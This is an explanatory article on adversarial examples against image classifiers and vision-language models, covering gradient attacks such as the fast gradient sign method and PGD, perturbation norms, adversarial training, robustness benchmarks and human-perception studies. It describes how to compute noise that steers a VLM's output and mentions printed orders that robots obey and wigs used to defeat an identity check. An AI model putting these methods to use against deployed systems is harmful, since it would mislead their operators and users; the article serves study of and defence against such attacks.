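# Human-Crafted Visual Attacks and Pixel-Noise Adversarial Examples: How People and Neural Networks See Differently

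## What it means to attack a system that recognises images

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err. In image recognition, these inputs fall roughly into two families. In a pixel-noise attack, a program uses a model's inner workings to compute tiny changes to many pixels, so that a person looking at the picture notices no difference. In a human-crafted attack, a person who knows or guesses how the model recognises images makes something to mislead it, such as a sticker, a handwritten word or a printed sign, which anyone can usually see.

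Research on attacking machine-learning systems began before neural networks became its main target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when researchers showed that crafted inputs could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently found how to compute such inputs for neural networks, and Szegedy's group showed that changes too small to see could fool networks that classify photographs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. The early work assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the classifier. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) dropped that assumption and showed that adversarial images could still fool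 a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

### From picture to answer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 800 by 600 pixels is 1.44 million numbers. A classifier takes these numbers and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

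In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) works through the simplest version of an image classifier by hand. The image has four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the labels are cat, dog and ship. Each label has one weight per pixel, plus a constant. The cat score is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the constant), so the answer is "dog", the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the right labels tend to score highest across a large set of pictures that people have labelled. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers.

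Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which division turns into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Changing a pixel slightly changes these probabilities slightly, which an attacker can exploit.

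The tool for doing so is the gradient with respect to the image. This is a list of sensitivities, one for each pixel value, and each gives the rate at which a chosen score changes as that value rises. In the four-pixel case, the gradient of the cat score is the row of cat weights: 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Brightening the first, third and fourth pixels by one step each and darkening the second by one step therefore raises the cat score by 2.8. That is small compared with the gap of more than 500 between the cat and dog scores, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the effects of changing them add up. In a deep network, the sensitivities differ from picture to picture. Software computes them with the same backward pass through the layers that it uses in training, but an attack uses the result to change the picture instead of the weights. OpenAI's *Attacking machine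 learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a photograph of an aeroplane, finds the direction that raises the probability of "cat", and changes the image slightly in that direction.

A classifier of this kind can answer only from its list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list. It has one network that turns images into vectors, or rows of numbers, and another that turns text into vectors of the same length. Training moves a picture's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes the candidate labels as phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. Its vision encoder, which in many VLMs is the image half of CLIP, converts the picture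 into vectors, and a language model processes these alongside the user's question. A VLM's answer may be a description, a decision or a command to a robot, so an attacker may want something other than a wrong label.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a model withstands attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. Security researchers describe the attacks they consider in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide this model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

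An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with a face-recognition lock. The intruder needs a targeted attack, because the lock will open only if the system mistakes them for someone who is allowed in.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals but may be able to send the model images and see its outputs. NIST counts an attacker who can send queries as black-box, while the 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* calls such attackers "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for those who cannot query the model at all. NIST's broader definition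 is more convenient here because most people who devise attacks by hand try them on the system and see the results.

Denying attackers access to a model protects it less than one might expect, because an attack made on one model tends to work on others, a property called transferability. An attacker can train a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and use the result against the target. According to NIST, this works partly because models that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Goodfellow adds that the attacker depends somewhat on luck if the substitute is trained on unrelated data, and has better odds if it is trained on the target's outputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold defenders to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that one should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

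### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker's capabilities are harder to state. If any change is allowed, the attacker can paint over the dog and draw a cat, and a model that then answers "cat" is correct. Researchers usually restrict pixel noise with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the size of the change, commonly measured by the L∞ or L2 norm.

If an attacker changes three grey pixels from 120, 64 and 200 to 123, 60 and 200, the differences are 3, −4 and 0. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference, which is 4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. A third measure, L0, counts the pixels that differ, here 2. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so this change is within the budget.

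The L2 and L∞ norms allow very different changes to a full-sized image. If an attacker changes every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 8 steps, the L2 length of the change is about 3,100. Changing every value in just one 18-by-18-pixel square by 100 steps gives about the same length. An L2 limit that allows the faint change across the whole image therefore also allows the conspicuous square, whereas an L∞ limit of 8 rules the square out. Goodfellow prefers L∞ for images for much this reason. It prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels and so erasing or drawing in part of a digit.

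A norm-bounded definition is easy to compute with but leaves a lot out. In a talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare two definitions of an adversarial example. The first covers any input that someone has crafted to fool a network, which they call correct but hard to formalise. The second covers only misclassified inputs within distance ε of a given input, which they call easy to formalise but incomplete. Stickers and signs meet the first definition but mostly fail the second, and critics add that real attackers don't keep their changes within ε.

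A small norm also doesn't guarantee that a change escapes notice. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a slight rotation or shift leaves a picture looking much the same but alters nearly every number in it. In two thumbnails, of a dog and a horse, it altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers. They then tested, with 399 online participants, whether changing only a few pixels could alter what people see. One of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor while watching the network's output, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. Participants named the original digit 3% of the time, compared with 95% for untouched digits and 97% for digits that an algorithm had altered by a similar amount.

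Participants saw small colour photographs, some of them altered within an L∞ budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25 steps out of 255. They correctly identified 91% of the untouched pictures, 79% of those the algorithm altered while trying to preserve the likeness, and 36% of those it altered to reduce the likeness. This budget is about three times the 8/255 in the example above, and Sharif and colleagues say that earlier attacks may well have been invisible. They show that, at this budget, the norm also permits changes that make pictures much harder for people to recognise.

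### Three questions inside one contrast

People who contrast human-crafted attacks with pixel noise usually conflate three questions: whether a person can see the change, whether an algorithm or a person designed it, and whether the model misperceives the scene or perceives it correctly and then misuses what it perceived. These look like a single question because the best-known pixel-noise case, a panda that a network labels "gibbon", differs on all three from a printed sign that a robot obeys, but other cases combine the answers differently.

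| Case | Can a person see it? | Who designed it? | What goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise that turns "panda" into "gibbon" | No | Algorithm | Misperception |
| Eyeglass frames with a computed pattern, against face recognition | Yes | Algorithm | Misperception |
| Wigs, against an online identity check | Yes | Person | Misperception |
| A misleading word on an object | Yes | Person | Somewhere between |
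| A printed order that a robot follows | Yes | Person | Misuse |
| The same order after a program has tuned its wording or colours | Yes | Both | Misuse |

The eyeglass frames belong with the stickers that researchers have put on stop signs and with adversarial patches, which are visible, often printed regions that change a model's output wherever they are placed. People can see all of these, but an optimisation produces the pattern or its position, which no person would have thought of unaided. The wigs come from a fraud case that NIST describes. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man got fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million scheme. To do this, he needed only a rough idea of what the software checked.

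A typographic attack puts a misleading word on an object, and it is hard to say whether a model fooled by it has misperceived the scene. A model that labels the object by the word has read the word correctly, so in one sense it perceives the scene well, but it has still misidentified the object.

Some combinations hardly occur. A person working alone cannot make pixel noise, because nobody can change a hundred thousand pixel values by a few steps each by hand, although a small rotation comes close to an inconspicuous attack that a person could choose. It is also rare, almost by definition, for a model to read something invisible correctly and then misuse it, because noise that means nothing to a person has no correct reading. Lettering too pale for people to notice but legible to a model would be an exception.

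The distinction between misperception and misuse matters most in practice. Better perception should help against the frames and the wigs, but it does not help against the printed instruction, because a model that reads signs more accurately also reads that instruction more accurately.

### Why human judgement is the standard, and where it gives out

Calling any of these outcomes an error requires a right answer, and in practice people supply it by labelling the pictures used in training and testing. The budget allows researchers to apply those labels to altered pictures too. If a change is too small to alter what the picture shows, the altered picture keeps the original label and nobody needs to check it. Goodfellow regards this as the real purpose of the budget, since it gives researchers an easy way to grade a model on pictures outside the data set. He calls it a common misconception that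 the changes have to be small in order to be imperceptible.

People also misidentify images. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the dhole, an Asian wild dog that few people could name. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone. Sharif and colleagues' participants got 5% of the untouched digits wrong, and Carlini and colleagues note that people appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look. Goodfellow argues that human labels are the best available approximation to the truth but do not define it. He once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model returned the single tag "material". His family were not certain either, but they could tell it was fruit, and their first guess was apple. That label is correct because the bag held an apple, and the family's guess is good evidence that it did. Models' mistakes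 also differ in kind from people's, since Carlini and colleagues observe that an attacker can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy on ordinary pictures to random guessing, well below what the least informed person would manage.

Goodfellow's answer works when the correct label is a fact that doesn't depend on how people read the picture. The hand-edited digits have no such label, because a drawn digit is whatever readers take it to be. If nearly everyone now reads a different digit, a network that agrees with them has made no mistake, but its answer is still an error under the norm-bounded definition. In such a case, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with their old labels, would teach it the wrong answer. Pictures designed to have two readings raise the same difficulty.

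Misuse requires another standard. A passer-by and a robot may read a printed order the same way, but the passer-by ignores it because a stranger's sign has no authority over them. What counts as an error for the robot depends on whose instructions its owner meant it to follow, which a set of labelled photographs doesn't show.

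## Pixel noise computed from gradients, and training against it

Creating pixel noise is a purely numerical problem and doesn't depend on whose instructions the model should follow. The attacker looks for small changes to the pixel values that move the model's scores as far as possible towards a wrong label. Adversarial training, the leading defence, solves the same problem repeatedly while the model learns.

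### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that works. They took a picture x, with its pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and picked a wrong label l. They wanted the change r with the smallest Euclidean length for which the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a simpler quantity:

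c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the number that training normally reduces by adjusting the network's weights. Here it is low when the network is confident in the wrong label, and the search reduces it by adjusting the picture. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the picture. A large c keeps the change small but the search may not reach the wrong label, while a small c lets it reach the label with a larger change than it needs. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner restate the method, which tries different values of c to find the adversarial picture closest to the original. For each value, a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS uses the gradient to improve the picture step by step.

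The search succeeded on every picture Szegedy and colleagues tried, for every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or less than two steps out of 255.

The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. In tests on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to people, but a network still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

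To test whether attacks transfer between networks, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then computed attacks on each. Attacks from the first two networks, made just large enough to fool the network they came from, caused the third to misclassify 5 to 6% of digits, compared with about 2% of untouched digits. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1, the error rose to 43% for attacks from the network of the same shape and 22% for attacks from the other. Random noise of that size caused 2.7% error. A minimal attack stops just past the original network's boundary between classes, so another network with a slightly different boundary may still answer correctly. The enlarged attacks are stronger evidence of transfer, because they worked on a network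 that had seen none of the same training pictures.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product across the eight layers is nearly 800,000. They cautioned that high limits allow for adversarial examples but don't prove that any exist. They tentatively suggested that adversarial pictures occupy tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of all pictures, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so an ordinary test picture would almost never fall into a pocket but would always be near one.

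### Many small changes that add up

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler explanation without pockets, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the plain weighted sum in the four-pixel classifier described earlier.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A simple model might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who knows the weights and may change each value by 2/255 can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Every change then increases the score, for a total rise of 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each value, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by √150,528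 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.03.

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, raising one label's score by 11.8 while the others stay fixed multiplies its odds by about 130,000, whereas a rise of 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03. For a picture with n values, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the aligned attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. With random signs, the shift grows only with the square root of n. Knowing the signs therefore increases the shift by a factor of √n, which is 2 for the four-pixel picture and 388 for the photograph. A person judging the change looks at its size per pixel, which is the same in both cases.

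In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights, x the picture and y its correct label. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the picture, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method needs one backward pass through the network, whereas the earlier search needed many. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with the panda that the network relabelled "gibbon". They set ε to 0.007, which on that network's scale matches the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

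They also tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the formula gives the worst possible change exactly. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Both tests let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, which would be very large for photographs. The team justified this by arguing that each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits.

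When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the computed direction, the wrong labels persisted over a broad range of ε, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The linear explanation also helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If any change that broadly agrees with the gradient can fool a network, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a change that fools one should often fool another. Where a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread the deep network's adversarial digits, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transferred mistakes, but not all of them.

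Later work has challenged the claim that networks are nearly linear. Many networks are linear only in pieces. Within a small region of the space of pictures, the output is an exact weighted sum of the pixels, but the weights change from one region to the next. A strict reading of the claim requires a picture and its attacked copy to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. Many small changes aligned with the gradient can still add up to a large change in the output, because the gradient only has to be roughly accurate over a short distance. It is a poor guide over longer distances, so the next generation of attacks took several steps instead of one.

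### Training on the worst case

Developers can train a network on attacks if software can compute them quickly. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial pictures into training, but their search was too slow to use on a large scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to compute fresh attacks at every stage of training, and gave equal weight to the loss on the ordinary picture and the loss on the attacked one. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, which fits the coin-tossing calculation. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its confidence was still 81.4% on average.

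Those figures describe attacks that take one step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked what it would take to withstand every attack within a budget, and wrote the goal as a problem inside a problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the budget allows, δ is one such change and L is the loss. The inner part searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss on a given picture. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible, averaged over the data. If the loss is low for the worst allowed change, it is low for all of them, so a full solution would guarantee protection against every attack in S, but not against changes outside S.

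For the inner part they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It then "projects" the result, which for an L∞ budget means moving any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. It then computes a new gradient and repeats. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the budget is 8, so it can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient points upwards for three steps, steps of 2 take it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection lowers the last value to 128. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curve where the fast method would continue in a straight line.

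PGD is not guaranteed to find the change that raises the loss most, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at widely separated changes, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

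The outer part is ordinary training, except that in each round the software attacks the current batch of pictures and updates the weights using the attacked versions. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network. Danskin's theorem shows that updating at the worst-case picture reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

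The strength of the attack used in training was crucial. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that such attacks produce, and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, because a small network that could learn the ordinary task could end up giving the same answer for every picture when trained against PGD. To resist the attack, the network's boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box of altered versions around each picture, which takes a more complicated shape than separating the pictures alone.

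Their best MNIST network got 98.8% of untouched digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3. CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. With a budget of 8/255, the network scored 87.3% on untouched pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by about eight points, from the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. Attacks computed on an ordinarily trained copy reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only to about 86%, while attacks from a separate adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

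### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The linear argument shows how tiny changes add up to a large one, but it doesn't explain why training would give weight to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training does so because these patterns in photographs predict the label well in the data, even though people can't make sense of them and a tiny change can reverse them. The paper calls them non-robust features. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

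Their decisive experiment used the attack to make training data. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and added pixel noise computed to make an ordinarily trained network classify it as a cat. The altered picture still looked like a dog, but they labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, picking the target labels at random, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

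The new network classified ordinary photographs well. It could not have learned this from the visible objects, because the labels had no connection with them. The useful information had to be in the noise, and it had to match something in real photographs of cats. If the noise had worked only because of quirks in the first network, the new one would have scored no better than chance.

In a second version, the target label depended on the original class, so that every dog picture might be labelled "cat". The visible dog then predicts the training label, so a network that learned from dog shapes would mislabel ordinary photographs. Networks trained on such sets still did much better than chance on the ordinary test. Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of set, keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those pictures, without any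 attacks, produced a network with appreciable resistance to attack.

This explains transferability more directly than the linear argument does, because two networks with different designs will share a weakness if both learned it from the data. Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs". The relabelling experiment cannot rule these out, because it shows only that enough of the noise was informative for a new network to learn from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not.

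*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes that the features are alien to people. It proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, the network's fault is that it relies too much on a small piece of evidence. Whiskers are a sensible sign of a cat, but a network that relied heavily on them would be easy to fool by altering a few faint lines.

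### The geometric account

A rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class, and needs no special patterns in the data. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives an early version. If all real pictures lay along a line, with cats one unit to the left of its centre and dogs one unit to the right, a boundary crossing the centre at a right angle would separate them and stay one unit from each. A boundary crossing there at only 5 degrees would also separate them perfectly, but it would pass within 0.09 units of both. Tests on real pictures would not reveal the difference, because those pictures all lie on the line, but an attacker could push a picture across the tilted boundary by moving it a short distance off the line.

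Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large these regions are. They defined the region for each class as every possible picture that a network gives that label with more than 90% probability. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied by dividing the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the result is (1 + 1)² ÷ (1² + 1²) = 2.

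A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the method of estimation, while the region that an ordinarily trained network labelled as that class had about 3,060. A random point in a room is usually much closer to a block that nearly fills the room than to a wire. Similarly, if the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every dog photograph is close to a picture that the network labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues modelled such a region as an ellipsoid. Its average squared distance from a random picture was about 500 when it had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072, compared with about 512 between two random pictures.

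The figure of 3,060 is uncertain because the samples start from random noise, which varies in every direction, and may keep much of that variety. The comparison across networks is better evidence. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with different degrees of protection. Networks whose regions had fewer dimensions withstood attacks better, and pictures lay further from those regions. Even the best protected networks had regions far larger than those of real photographs. The link between fewer dimensions and better resistance is a correlation, and adversarial training might shrink the regions and protect the network in separate ways.

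Each account explains something the other does not. A large "cat" region does not imply that a new network could learn to recognise cats from the noise that led into it. Non-robust features do not by themselves explain why a search starting from random noise so easily reaches a confident "cat". Both may contribute, in proportions that vary from one adversarial example to the next.

### Gradients that people can read

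If ordinary networks rely on faint patterns, adversarial training should make them do so less. A pattern that an attacker can reverse within the budget no longer helps to reduce the loss, so training should favour patterns too large or too strong for the attacker to erase. People can see many of these patterns.

The weights and gradients support this. The weights of the linear classifier for 3s and 7s look like meaningless speckle, although they separate the digits almost perfectly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training made a deeper network's weights much more localised and easier to interpret. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues reported that an ordinary network's gradient, displayed as an image, looks like static, while an adversarially trained network's gradient shows features people recognise, such as the object's edges.

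Robust networks agree with people only partly. Salvatore and colleagues generated pictures that the most robust networks confidently assigned to a class, and saw signs of agreement with human perception only for the few classes whose regions had shrunk to nearly the size of those of real photographs. Even partial agreement matters to an attacker once protection is strong, because if the gradient points towards visible features of another class, following it starts to add those features to the picture.

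### How far adversarial training has come

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, because many published defences had looked strong only under weak attacks. It scores every defence with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. The score is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. It is an upper estimate of the model's robustness, because a better attack may still be found.

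The method of Mądry and colleagues held up well. In an early edition, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gave it 44.04%, close to the original 45.8%, while four later defences scored below 2%. An ordinarily trained network scores 0%. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best entry from a paper of each year shows how the field has moved:

| Year of paper | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on untouched pictures |
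|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The 2024 entry was still first on Croce and colleagues' list as of February 2026. The best entry on ImageNet scored 59.68%, with half the budget. The best on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, scored 42.66%.

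Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, but it requires more computation than before. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who produced the leading entry, estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a ten-step attack on every picture makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. They also trained their network on 300 million pictures made by an image generator, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training pictures.

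To find out whether more computing would finish the job, they trained hundreds of networks and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the resources spent:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not, so it sets a lower limit. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones.

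According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. With the same computing budget, the team trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and beat the old record by about one point. The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the team's best network. The team equates 10³⁰ operations to some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This forecast gives a rough scale at best, because it reaches far beyond the data and is based on one family of networks and one set of small pictures. Still, it suggests that larger versions of the present method won't close the gap with humans.

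### Where people misread the attacked pictures too

A floor on the loss might mean that the method is flawed, or that some test pictures have no right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a VLM from OpenAI, classified them and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three team members then classified the same pictures without the noise.

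Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If we assume people would have got the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off. GPT-4 identified 44.12% of the difficult pictures.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid because the noise had made the labelled object too hard to recognize. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the picture appeared to show an object of the wrong class. Most of the rest showed no clear object. When the team removed the invalid pictures, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

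Sharif and colleagues found that a budget of about 25 steps out of 255 can hide what a picture shows, but here 8 steps were enough. This is probably because of how adversarial training changes a network's gradients. Meaningless speckle can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a well-protected one has to follow gradients that correspond to visible features, and in a picture only 32 pixels wide, a faint change can make one animal look like another. The original label therefore becomes a less reliable standard for judging defences as they improve. Psychologists have directly tested whether people also sense the noise aimed at ordinary networks.

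The human test is small and its subjects were the researchers themselves, so the close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck. A safer, more modest conclusion is that a fault in the test explains some of the gap between 74% and 100%, but not most of the gap between 74% and 90%, since people could still name the object in 1,902 of the pictures that the network got wrong.

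### Vision-language models

VLMs inherit the problem through their vision encoders. An attacker with access to the weights can choose a sentence for the model to write, backpropagate through the language model and the encoder to find how each pixel affects that sentence's probability, and change the pixels to raise it. By 2023, researchers had shown that such images can control what a generative model writes.

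Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard version of CLIP in 2026 and found that its broad training had not removed the weakness. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption. Against a short phrase such as "an image of a cat", a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 and random noise about 0.25. Starting from noise and following the gradient, the team produced pictures that scored at least 0.6, twice as high as real photographs. These pictures varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave the same result as a meaningful one.

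Adversarial training is much harder to apply at this scale. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that large models are already very expensive to train without it, and that several research groups doubt it is a practical way to protect them. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ operations, and it reached 74% accuracy under attack on tiny pictures from ten classes. A VLM accepts photographs of anything, at far higher resolution, and answers in open-ended text. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect it either, since an attacker can use a public encoder such as CLIP as a substitute.

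## What people see in images computed to fool machines

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on noise computed from a network with unusually strong protection against adversarial attacks. Attackers usually compute noise on ordinary networks, and for years most researchers assumed that such noise had no effect on people.

Several teams have since tested the assumption. Their results are easy to misstate because "adversarial images affect people" can mean three things. The strongest claim is that the noise makes people report the wrong object. A weaker claim is that it biases them slightly. They still see a vase, but if the noise pushes the picture towards "cat", they are a little more likely to choose it when asked which of two vases looks more like a cat. A separate claim is that people can work out what a machine would call a picture, which they may be able to do without seeing that object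 in it.

### A glimpse of a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated the human viewer as a black-box target. Nobody can compute gradients for a brain, so they computed each picture's noise on ten networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. They used ten because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail viewers wouldn't see. They let each pixel value change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the changes would be noticeable on a screen but too small to alter what a person with unlimited time would call the object.

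The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns that interrupted processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures had no noise, some had noise aimed at the other class in the pair, and some had the same kind of noise turned upside down. The upside-down noise is a good control because it has the same strength and texture but doesn't line up with the picture. It changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the aligned noise fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

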